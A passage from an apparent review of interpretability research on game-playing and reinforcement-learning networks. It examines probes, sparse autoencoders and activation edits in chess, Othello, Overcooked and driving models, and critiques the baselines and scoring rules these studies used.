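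Cruz extended the analysis to longer lines. The signal weakened for later moves, and by the seventh move, counting both players' turns, the probe did only slightly better than on a random network. In 609 puzzles where Leela's output did not clearly favor either of two first moves, disrupting the follow-up square of one line often made the other line's first move more likely. This suggests that the network compares the two lines, although Cruz says the experiments can't show whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

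### When the right move loses out

The network can find the winning line and still play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked for such cases in the same Leela network. Their study first appeared as *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, and the figures here come from a late 2026 revision.

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped early. They switched off the blocks after a chosen layer, passed the activations to the output stage, and read off the top-ranked move. In some puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. They call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them. They kept only puzzles in which the full network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves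 had been played, so it could evidently follow the winning line.

Some of these early successes could be luck, since there are 15 layers to choose from. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The probe for the follow-up square reached 79%, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Patching showed the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, cutting the single attention weight from the follow-up square to the first move's square did more damage than cutting that head's other 4,095 weights. In 63.4%, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention block, so only the final MLP could have overturned it.

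The moves that won and lost had a clear pattern. In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced it with a quiet move. To measure this tendency, Sandmann and colleagues took hand-written scores for features such as king safety from an older version of Stockfish, and calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change them:

```
preference for c at layer l = Σ_m π_l(m) [c(after m) − c(before m)]
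```

Here π_l(m) is the probability that layer l assigns to move m, and c is the score of one feature. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while later layers gave more weight to the player's own safety.

To test whether this shift causes the errors, they used ordinary positions rather than puzzles to find a change to the activations that would make the final network give less weight to the opponent's threats. Adding that change just before the last layer recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger gain than random changes of the same size produced.

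This is good evidence that a learned preference for safety contributes to the errors. It is weaker evidence that the edit lets the network play solutions it had already found by look-ahead, because the edited network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had got right. Most puzzle solutions are aggressive, so pushing the network towards aggressive moves will sometimes help whether or not it has found the solution. The edit also made the network fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved.

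Leela's network learns to match the results of a search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles to check whether training would have rewarded the network's wrong moves. The search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move on average, so the training target would have favoured the solution. The preference for quiet moves is therefore probably a habit that works in most positions but fails in these. Even a causally active representation of the right move doesn't guarantee that the network plays it.

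### Concepts from unfamiliar starting positions

The Leela puzzles come from ordinary chess, where both a network and its probes may rely on familiar arrangements of pieces. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) built a test set from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on each player's back row, which makes memorised openings useless. The set contains 240 positions from high-level games, 40 for each of six concepts, all labelled by expert players.

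They probed a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search, but plays Chess960 much worse. Their most accurate probe was a sparse linear one, trained to give positions with the concept a higher score than positions without it:

| Concept | Standard to standard | Standard to Chess960 | Chess960 to Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
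| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

Each column gives the training set and then the test set. Guessing would score 50%, so the probes keep much of their accuracy in the new positions. Lomasov and colleagues describe a fall of 10–20% and conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns, but the falls across their three probe types range from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points.

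The conclusion about memorisation is also too strong, because the probe itself may have failed to transfer. It was trained on standard positions and could have learned cues that happen to correlate with a concept in those positions. Probes trained directly on Chess960 don't resolve this, since they had at most 240 training positions.

Accuracy also fell with depth, from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift away from human concepts. But they report no scores for probes on the raw board or on an untrained network, so the high early scores may partly reflect how much of the input those layers still carry. The deeper layers may also discard information that is no longer needed to choose a move. They didn't edit the activations or check whether the model plays worse where the probes fail, so their results don't show whether the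 network uses the concepts that can be decoded from it.

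## A test suite for sparse autoencoders built on chess and Othello

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Researchers hope that each feature in its learned dictionary will stand for something a person can recognise. Editing chess networks with such features has had mixed results, and it is hard to tell whether a dictionary is good. Chess and Othello help because researchers already know much of what the features should represent.

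### What the autoencoder learns

For an activation x, a standard sparse autoencoder computes

```
f    = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)
x'   = W_d f + b_d
loss = |x − x'| + λ Σ f_i
```

Here f contains one number for each feature in the dictionary, and each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. The first part of the loss penalises a poor reconstruction x'. The second penalises active features, so most of the numbers in f end up at zero. A dictionary for an activation of 512 numbers might have 4,096 or 8,192 features.

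A dictionary that large makes sense if networks use overlapping directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence for this and the methods for recovering such features.

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how few features are active at once (a count called L0) and by how well the network still predicts when x' replaces x. Neither measure shows whether the features are the right ones. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match in the dictionary. Nobody has a list of the true directions for a language model to compare against. According to Karvonen's post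 *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, the main method in 2024 was to look at inputs that activated a feature and judge by intuition.

### Boards as an answer key

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders for each of two games, chess and Othello. They used activations after the sixth layer of Othello-GPT and of Karvonen's eight-layer chess network. Both networks had learned from games, and linear probes had already recovered the board from both.

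Their answer key is a list of board state properties, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Each property is a function g from boards to 0 or 1.

| Set of properties | Count |
|---|---|
| Chess: one of 12 kinds of piece on one of 64 squares | 768 |
| Othello: one of two kinds of disc on one of 64 squares | 128 |
| Chess strategy: 12 facts about the whole board, 64 threatened squares, 64 squares open to a legal move | 140 |

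Othello has no strategy list because its network learned from random moves. The researchers used only activations from just before White's move, so that "mine" always meant White.

The first score, coverage, measures whether the dictionary contains a separate feature for each property. A feature counts as "on" when it exceeds a fraction t of its highest recorded value. Precision P is then the share of its "on" positions in which the property holds, and recall R is the share of positions with the property in which the feature is on:

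```
F1       = 2PR / (P + R)
coverage = average over all g of the best F1 any one feature gets for g
```

The researchers try values of t from 0 to 0.9 and keep the best result. Suppose the list has three properties: a white knight on f3, a black bishop on g4 and a white pawn on e4. The best feature for the knight is on in 100 positions, 90 of which have the knight, and off in 10 other positions that have it. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. If the best features for the bishop and the pawn have F1 scores of 0.5 and 0.7, coverage is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.70.

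However, a network might store common arrangements of pieces instead of single squares. Earlier work on Othello-GPT looked for features with both high precision and high recall, and found them for only 33 of 192 possible square states. The second score, board reconstruction, therefore requires only high precision. Using 1,000 games, the researchers list for each feature the properties that hold at least 95% of the time when it is on. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a property holds whenever any feature with that property on its list is on. They compute F1 for each board, ignoring empty squares, and average over boards.

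Karvonen's post gives an example from the chess network. When feature 172 is active at all, there is a 98% chance that a white knight is on f3 and a 79% chance that a black bishop is on g4. When its activation is above half its maximum, the chance of the bishop being there rises to 98%, so the feature then counts towards both pieces.

For example, suppose a board has four pieces: a white knight on f3, a black bishop on g4, a white pawn on e4 and a black pawn on d6. Three features are on. The first is listed for the knight and the bishop, the second for the pawn on e4, and the third for a black pawn on d5, which is wrong in this position. Three of the four predictions are right, and they cover three of the four pieces on the board, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75.

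The method doesn't establish what a feature means. A reader of the post asked whether feature 172 might represent an opening, which would also predict where several pieces stand. The feature would get the same reconstruction score whether it represented the opening or the positions of those pieces.

### Baselines and easy properties

These are the best scores for pieces and discs:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
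|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders evidently found board information that came from training the network, though less than the probes, which had the advantage of learning from the labels. The exact chess figures are less certain, because an appendix to the paper lists best scores of 0.41 and 0.67 for the same pieces.

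Karvonen and colleagues also excluded pieces still on their starting squares from the reconstruction score. Most pieces are unmoved early in a game, so the move number alone reveals much of the board. An autoencoder on the chess network's first layer scored 0.52 with those pieces included and 0.01 without them, which fits the probe results showing very little board information in that layer. Autoencoders on later layers still scored high without them.

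The strategy concepts had no such correction, and a random network does well on some of them:

| Chess concept, for the player to move | Linear probe | Coverage, trained network | Coverage, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| May still castle | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
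| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

The 0.90 for en passant is impressive because this special pawn capture is available for one move only. The 0.54 for "can give check" is not impressive, because a feature that is always on could score almost as high. Such a feature has perfect recall, and its precision is the share q of positions with the property, so its F1 is 2q / (1 + q), or 0.52 if a player can give check in 35% of positions. Coverage therefore has a floor that depends on how common each property is, and you can't see that floor in an average over the whole list.

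### Which training method is best?

The researchers built the suite partly to test their own training method, p-annealing. The usual penalty grows in proportion to a feature's activation, so it pushes even the right features to be too weak. They replaced it with

```
penalty = λ Σ f_i^p
```

and lowered p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 1, raising an activation from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the sum. At p = 0.2 it adds only 0.15, so the loss mostly penalises the number of active features and not their strength. Starting at 0.2 would make the training more likely to get stuck in a poor solution.

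Karvonen and colleagues compared standard autoencoders with Gated ones, which calculate separately whether a feature is on and how strong it is. They trained both kinds with and without p-annealing. Standard autoencoders trained with p-annealing did better than those trained without it, and had about the same coverage as Gated ones. The Gated ones preserved the network's predictions better but needed 50% more computation per pass. The researchers concluded that p-annealing performs about as well as the Gated design with less computation.

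They also found that dictionaries of 8,192 features scored higher than those of 4,096, although the older measures showed no difference. They counted this in the suite's favour, since larger dictionaries have more capacity. But coverage counts only the best feature for each property, and the best of 8,192 candidates will tend to beat the best of 4,096 even when the features are no better on average. Comparing the two sizes on a random network would show how much of the gain comes from having more candidates.

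The same problem affects comparisons between networks. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, used the suite to score the MLP neurons of chess networks directly, without an autoencoder. A mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token to two of eight parallel MLPs, had a reconstruction score of 0.734, compared with 0.608 for an ordinary network with the same number of active parameters, but it also had about four times as many neurons to choose from. They then replaced the activation function with ReLU so that fewer neurons were active. This is a fairer test because the number of neurons stayed the same, and it raised reconstruction to 0.829 but left coverage almost unchanged.

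### A design the suite could not separate

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) addresses two faults that get worse in larger dictionaries. In feature splitting, a general feature such as "punctuation mark" breaks up into features for commas, full stops and question marks. In feature absorption, the general feature survives but misses some cases. For example, a feature for female names may stop responding to "Lily" once "Lily" has its own feature.

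A Matryoshka autoencoder trains several nested dictionaries together. The first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The early features therefore can't leave gaps for later ones to fill. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 40 features active per token, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a similar design without nesting.

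On the chess network, however, Matryoshka autoencoders did about as well as four other designs on coverage and reconstruction with up to about 150 active features, and slightly worse with more. Bussmann and colleagues note that 150 is a lot for a network with only 512 dimensions, and they put more weight on the language-model results.

The scoring rules may also explain part of this. If "knight on f3" splits into ten features for ten different situations, each can still have high precision, and reconstruction combines them without penalty. Piece positions also form a flat list, with no general concepts above the specific ones. Splitting should lower coverage, though, so this can't be the whole explanation.

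The language-model tests also have problems. Shi and colleagues report that Chanin audited two tests on which the Matryoshka design had done especially well. When Chanin ran one of them on artificial data, a dictionary of exactly correct features scored lower than 11 of 35 learned dictionaries. The audit did not cover the absorption measure, which still favours the Matryoshka design. The chess result therefore doesn't refute the design, but it shows that an improvement on one kind of test may not appear on another.

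### The 0.667 limit and illegal moves

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that no autoencoder can get an Othello coverage above 0.667 under the suite's normalisation. Each of the 64 squares can be "mine", "theirs" or blank, which makes 192 properties. The suite leaves out the blank ones but still divides by 192:

```
highest possible coverage = (128 × 1 + 64 × 0) / 192 = 0.667
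```

The formula in the 2024 paper would give a maximum score of 1 when applied to its stated list of 128 properties. If the paper's Othello autoencoder scores were calculated with the same denominator as Cao and colleagues used, correcting them raises the best one from 0.52 to 0.78. The linear probe's score of 0.99 is higher than that denominator allows, so it must have been calculated with a different one. The published table would then make the autoencoders look further behind the probe than they were.

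The correction also raises the random network's score from 0.27 to about 0.41. If 46% of squares are empty, as in Garg's sample of random games, a typical disc property would hold about 27% of the time, and a feature that was always on would get an F1 of about 0.43. The random network's score may therefore be mostly due to how common the discs are. The correction doesn't change the rankings of Othello autoencoders, because it multiplies all their scores by 1.5.

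Cao and colleagues used the suite to choose autoencoders for studying whether Othello-GPT's activations show that a move was illegal. Of the 1,000 whole games they sampled from the network, 885 contained only legal moves. The error rate was about 0.2% per move, higher than the 0.01% for the network's top predictions because sampling sometimes picks an unlikely move.

They sorted illegal moves into three classes: moves to an occupied square, moves to an empty square that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. To train probes, they replaced one move in real games with an illegal one. A linear probe separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Another probe sorted moves into "legal" and the three illegal classes with 78% accuracy, where guessing gives 25%. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, although those can be identified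 from just the earlier moves and the four starting squares.

They also tried a detector that needs no labels. It measures how far the activation z moves from one position to the next:

```
d_t = |z_t − z_(t−1)|
```

After adjusting for move number, they compared the four steps starting at a move with the four before it. Illegal moves tended to make the steps unusually short. The detector scored an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. This rose to 76% for moves that trap no discs and fell to 60% for moves to occupied squares.

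Measuring the steps in autoencoder features instead of raw activations helped with some designs. The best of the eight autoencoders, a Gated autoencoder, reached about 75%. Cao and colleagues matched the eight autoencoders for the number of active features, but the autoencoders' reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. The detector would make many mistakes in practice, because at the threshold they chose for raw activations it also flagged 37% of legal moves. It is unknown whether the network uses this signal.

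### Autoencoders and probes, layer by layer

The suite's main results come from one layer. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, compared autoencoders with linear probes at all eight layers of an Othello-GPT they trained. Probe accuracy rose with depth, whereas the autoencoder features that best predicted tile colour were concentrated on corners and edges in the first layer, with more of them concerning the central tiles in layers 2 and 4. Du and colleagues combined ten training runs to map these features and concluded that autoencoders give a clearer picture of what each layer learns.

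Their comparison doesn't really support that conclusion, because the two sets of maps measure different things. The autoencoder maps count features that predict a tile's state well, while the probe maps count MLP neurons whose weights point in a similar direction to the probe. The probe maps could look more scattered just because single neurons are a poor unit of analysis.

They also looked for features that track stable discs, which no later move can flip. Such features were most common in layers 2 to 4, though a few predicted stability on six or seven tiles even in the last layer. Most of the highest scores were for corners and nearby edge tiles. A corner disc is stable as soon as it is played, so here too a simpler feature would score well, such as one that only detects an occupied corner, or even one that becomes active late in the game. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the features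 may represent corners and edges instead of stability, and that the results varied between two training runs.

### Who chooses the concepts

A researcher's list of concepts may include some that the network doesn't represent. Linear probes scored below 0.95 on 6 of the 15 groups of chess properties, including forks and pins, and the autoencoders did badly on most of the same ones. The autoencoders' low coverage of forks may mean that their dictionaries are poor, or that the network has no clear representation of forks. Karvonen and colleagues say that further experiments would be needed to determine whether the network represents these concepts at all.

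A list can also leave out things the network represents. Othello-GPT has directions for empty squares and for discs that have just flipped, and the chess network encodes something related to the players' strength. A dictionary would not score higher for capturing these. Even the "mine" and "yours" labels came from earlier probing, and the same features would have scored worse with black and white labels across both players' turns.

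A concept can also have the wrong boundaries. A post on the chess network, *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check*, describes features that respond only to check from one kind of piece, such as a knight. Strongly activating the check features made the network much more likely to move its king, so it does use them. But game records mark check with a "+", and without that symbol, almost none of the features became active. The network then had nearly a 40% chance of choosing an illegal move that ignored the check.

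The suite's perfect score for check may therefore come largely from reading a written symbol, not from working out that a piece attacks the king. The comparison with a random network did not reveal this, probably because a network has to learn to carry the "+" forward to the next move. Removing the symbol from the test games would reveal any such shortcut, just as leaving out pieces on their starting squares did for the board.

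## Teammates and opponents in agents trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the agents that researchers have probed for information about teammates and opponents are recurrent or simple feed-forward networks, not transformers. They matter because probing for awareness of other agents began with them, before similar work on agents' beliefs in transformers. They are also small enough to retrain under different conditions, which has produced some of the best controls.

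In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A feed-forward agent chooses each action from its current observation alone. A recurrent agent also has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and that can carry information from earlier observations. If the agent's partners differ, its hidden state may contain information about its current partner.

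### Forty questions about capture the flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two each try to take the flag from the other team's base and carry it back to their own. A tagged player drops any flag it holds and returns to its base. Each agent sees only the pixels in front of it, and the map changes from game to game. The researchers trained 30 agents together for about 450,000 games, drawing teammates and opponents from the same group.

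To find out what the agents had learned, the researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game. They asked each one about five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which made 200 features. Many questions concerned the agent itself, such as whether it had the flag or would soon be in the opponents' base. Others concerned other players, such as whether the agent had recently seen its teammate. The researchers took the answers for 4.5 million situations from the game engine, trained a linear probe for each feature, and tested the probes on whole games left out of training.

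The 200 features are less varied than their number suggests. The agents receive 15 observations per second, so 20 frames cover at most about 1.3 seconds, and a teammate who has the flag now will usually still have it a second later.

The agents learned about other players fairly late in training. They first learned about their own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. They learned immediately useful information about the flag before information about tagging or the teammate's situation. After about 45,000 games, the network represented whether the teammate was holding the flag, but this information was spread over many neurons. It took until about 200,000 games for a single neuron to become active only when the teammate was holding the flag.

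The best-known score from this study is for a probe that tests whether both flags are lying away from their bases. The probe scored 91%, compared with 70% when applied to an agent trained by playing against copies of itself. Chance is 50%. This result is about the flags and only indirectly about the players.

The agents may also have read some of the information directly from the screen, which displays the status of the flags. Jaderberg and colleagues found that a neuron tracking whether an opponent holds a flag was sensitive to this display at the moment the flag was returned. They also counted a neuron as selective if it reached 97% accuracy over all time steps, which is a loose standard for rare events because always answering "no" would meet it for anything that happens less than 3% of the time.

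The researchers didn't edit the activations, so it is unknown whether the agents used the information the probes found. The agents' behaviour doesn't show whether they did either. They often followed their teammates midway through training but mostly stopped later. In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) attribute this change to a more complementary style of cooperation.

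### Where is the other agent going?

Also in 2018, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues probed for another agent's goal in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* Three agents move around a flat space with three landmarks, and they get the most reward if each covers a different landmark without collisions. Each agent is a feed-forward network with two hidden layers of 128 units. Its input is 14 numbers that give its own position and velocity, and the positions of the landmarks and the other agents relative to itself.

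The researchers recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps each. For each step, they trained a linear readout to predict which landmark another agent would be covering at the end of the episode. The readout was 50–70% accurate when trained on the first hidden layer, compared with 33% by chance. It was less accurate when trained on the raw observation or the second hidden layer, and no better than chance when trained on the agent's actions.

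The first layer computes its activations from the observation, so its higher score means that it has made the information easier to read. The readout therefore recovered more than a weighted sum of the coordinates already gives. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that the second layer scores lower because it focuses on the agent's own next action. The chance-level score from the actions is weak evidence about whether the agent uses the information, because an acceleration to the left doesn't identify a landmark without the landmarks' positions.

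The comparison doesn't show that training produced the easier form. Which landmark an agent is closest to depends on distances, which a weighted sum of coordinates can't compute. A hidden layer with random weights would also provide many nonlinear combinations of the coordinates, and a linear readout might do better from those than from the coordinates themselves. A random network would therefore have been a useful baseline for this task, although it is a weak one for Othello.

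Part of the 50–70% score may also come from the agent's own plan. If the agents end up on three different landmarks, knowing where one is heading leaves only two options for each of the others, and guessing between those two is right half the time. Information about the agent's own destination was available to the readouts, which generally predicted it better than the other agents' destinations.

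"Intention" also overstates what the label measures, which is where the other agent ended up. These agents have no memory and don't observe the others' velocities, so they can't tell which way anyone is moving. The readouts beat chance even at the first step, but they probably recover something closer to a guess from the current layout, such as that an agent will go to the nearest landmark.

The researchers found one serious problem with the labels. Under the standard training method, agents came to favour particular landmarks. In one run, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three, so a readout could predict its goal almost perfectly without using the activations. To fix this, the researchers shuffled the order of the agents at the start of every episode, so that none of them could rely on a particular partner favouring a particular landmark. The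 50–70% figure comes from agents trained this way.

Matiisen and colleagues then paired one trained agent with two "Sheldon" agents, each of which always goes straight to its own fixed landmark. When trained without shuffling, agent 3 completed the team's task in 78% of episodes if its favourite landmark was the free one, but in only 5% and 2% if one of the other two was free. Agents trained with shuffling did about as well with the Sheldon agents as with their training partners. A high readout score on familiar partners would not have revealed this difference.

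### Partners who differ in speed

One way to give an agent a model of its partner is to train it on labelled intentions. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) does this in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with labels such as the intention to pick up an onion. Finding intentions inside that network would be unsurprising, because it is trained to predict them. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) used the same game to test whether an agent learns to represent its partner when rewarded only for making soup.

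They divided the work into two tasks, putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup. Each partner has a cooldown for each task, the number of steps it waits between actions. A partner with cooldowns of 1 and 9, for example, is quick with ingredients and slow at serving. The main agent has a cooldown of 2 for both tasks and an extra action that sets which task the partner works on. It never receives the partner's cooldowns, so it has to infer them from what happens in the kitchen. This makes them latent variables, like the players' ratings in the chess networks.

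The agent is a recurrent network with a hidden state of 128 numbers. The researchers drew each cooldown separately from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 during training, and used 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 for testing. The paper describes the test partners as unseen, although the two lists share the values 2 and 3. Across five kitchen layouts, the agent made more soup with these partners than an agent without memory or one trained with a single partner. It was also better at putting partners on the task they were faster at.

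Mon-Williams and colleagues then compared the hidden states of agents from three training conditions. Linear probes predicted the partner's speed at each task from the hidden states averaged up to a given time:

| Training condition | Partners vary | Agent sets the partner's task | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Yes | Highest |
| Single partner | No | Yes | Middle |
| No influence | Yes | No | Lowest |

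At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Accuracy then rose in all three conditions as the agents spent more time with their partners.

The probe's score rose in the single-partner condition, even though training gave that agent no reason to tell partners apart. Its hidden state carried information about partners' speed because a recurrent network keeps some record of what it has observed, and slow and fast partners affect the kitchen differently. With a high score from the full agent alone, the researchers could not have separated this leftover information from anything the agent had learned to track.

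Comparing agents trained under different conditions helps to separate the possible explanations. All three agents have the same kind of network, so the extra accuracy in the full condition can't come from the architecture. It can't come from exposure to varied partners alone either, because the no-influence agent had that exposure and scored lowest. The result also matches what the hypothesis predicted in advance, that an agent should represent its partner's abilities if it can make decisions that depend on them. An incidental observation in the paper also supports the hypothesis. When the main agent was too fast, it learned a policy that ignored the partner's properties, presumably because it could do most of the work itself.

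This is stronger evidence than a comparison with random weights, but the conditions differed in what the agents saw as well as in the pressure to learn. In the no-influence condition, the partner switched tasks halfway through the episode so that the agent could observe both. Before the switch, no network could have known the partner's speed at the other task, because the two speeds were independent. This lowered the best possible probe performance during that period, and the later averages still included hidden states from it.

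The agent's own decisions may also have affected the scores. In the full condition, an agent that has put its partner on ingredients probably has that choice in its hidden state, and the choice is a clue that the partner is fast with ingredients. The single-partner agent makes such choices less well, and the no-influence agent doesn't make them at all. That would produce the ranking in the table. Running identical recorded episodes through all three networks would remove both differences, and any remaining gap would come from the information the networks had learned to retain.

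The researchers ran 20 episodes with each partner and put 16 in the training set and four in the test set, so every partner appeared in both. A probe could therefore do well by identifying individual partners instead of measuring their speed on a common scale. This was possible in all three conditions, so it can't easily explain the gap between them, but it weakens the claim that the probes generalise to new partners. The probe data also includes 46 partners, while the test cooldowns allow only 25 pairs, so some partners must have had other speeds.

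### Switched partners and blind agents

In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through a 600-step episode. The first partner was fast with ingredients and slow at serving, and the second was the reverse. Soup production recovered after the switch in all three layouts tested. The agent kept the first partner mostly on ingredients and moved the second mostly to serving. In a two-dimensional map of the hidden states, the agent's state also moved from the region typical of the first kind of partner to that of the second.

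Half of the agent's training episodes had included a switch at an unpredictable time, so it had learned to cope with switches. The experiment still shows that the agent does not form one impression early in the episode and stick to it. But the switch changes the partner's behaviour, and therefore what the agent observes. Those observations could determine both the hidden state and the agent's decisions without one causing the other.

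The researchers also trained "blind" agents, which cannot see their partner and receive only their own location and orientation and what they are holding. Their training partners only prepared ingredients and varied in how often they acted at random, from never to always. With new partners, the blind agents averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory.

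The soup counts are not enough to support Mon-Williams and colleagues' conclusion that partner modelling emerges even in blind agents. An agent might do well by going to the pot, finding out whether there is soup to collect, and fetching ingredients if there isn't. This strategy requires memory and works with both good and bad partners, but it need not involve estimating the partner's competence. A probe for the partner's rate of random actions would be a more direct test, with the single-partner agent as the baseline.

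None of these experiments edits the hidden state, so they do not show whether the agent uses the information that the probes recover. The paper's proposed future work could test this by starting an agent with the final hidden state from an earlier episode and checking whether it adapts faster to the same partner. Starting with a state from an episode with the opposite kind of partner would be more informative, because an agent that uses the information should begin by giving the new partner the wrong task.

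### A corridor experiment that went wrong

In the blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao (2026) tried to edit an agent's information about its partner. Cao followed the approach of Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, who decoded an agent's planned moves in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They showed that probes on the raw board did much worse, and they steered the agent by editing the plan.

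Cao built a 9×7 grid with three corridors leading to three goals. Each of two agents knows its own goal but not its partner's, and they lose reward if they collide in a corridor. Both are convolutional recurrent networks, whose hidden state keeps the layout of the grid. A linear probe on one agent's activations predicted which corridor the partner would take. The probe's F1 score, averaged over the three corridors, rose from 0.344 at the start, about chance, to 0.903 by step five.

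To test whether the agent used this information, Cao added the probe's direction for a different corridor to the activations during an episode. This slightly shifted the probabilities of the agent's next action but did not change its route. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, by a factor of 1.35.

Cao's explanation is that the probe found a direction that predicts the partner's corridor but differs from the one the agent's policy uses. This is possible, since a probe is trained only to predict. But the agent could see its partner again on the next step, and that observation may have overwritten the edit, much as a later layer of Othello-GPT restored a disc's original colour after a single edit.

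The high F1 score may also be less impressive than it looks. By step five, the partner may have walked most of the way to its corridor, in which case its position alone would give the answer. Cao doesn't report a probe on the raw grid, which would show how much the agent adds beyond the partner's position. The probe may therefore have found only where the partner is, in which case there would be little reason to expect an edit to change what the agent believes about the partner's goal.

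Another problem, according to Cao, is that the two agents share one set of weights. The probe started at chance, so the shared weights evidently didn't reveal the private goal. But a partner that runs the same network is unusually predictable, and what an agent learns about it may not carry over to other partners. Cao plans to train the agents separately.

The method also failed in bigger games. When Cao trained two agents on Sokoban levels designed for one player, one agent solved the puzzle while the other stood in a corner, so there was little partner behaviour to predict. For Overcooked, Cao used ready-made recurrent agents that compress the whole kitchen into 64 numbers. Adding the probe's direction for a dish to the activations lowered the team's score by 20 points, but Cao couldn't tell where the agent now took the dish to be, or who it took to be holding it, because the activations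 don't preserve the kitchen's layout.

### Predicting other cars

Researchers have edited predictions about other agents more successfully in driving. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied three models trained on recorded traffic scenes. The first learned to copy human drivers and, unlike most agents in this section, is a transformer. It encodes its own car, the other vehicles and the road separately, then combines these encodings through attention layers. The second is a feed-forward policy trained by reinforcement learning. The third, SMART, predicts the movements of many vehicles at once.

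Linear probes predicted which cell of an 8×8 grid another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Jeon and colleagues compared each probe with one trained on the raw input. These are the gains in F1 score, averaged over the cells:

| Policy | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies humans, 80,000 scenes | 0.061 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 scenes | 0.073 | 0.076 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
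| Reinforcement learning, 10,000 scenes | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.006 | −0.008 |

For the policy that copies humans, the F1 score itself stayed below 10%, while probes for its own car's future position scored above 50%. The policy encodes where it is going much more clearly than where anyone else is. The gains over the raw input are real, but they have the same weakness as those in the navigation study. Turning coordinates into grid cells is a nonlinear step, and even an untrained layer might help with it.

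The reinforcement-learning policy's driving improved without better predictions. As the number of scenes rose from 1,000 to 10,000, its rate of collisions with other vehicles fell from 6.0% to 2.3%, while the probes' advantage shrank and, for predictions four seconds ahead, disappeared. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the policy came to focus on the near future.

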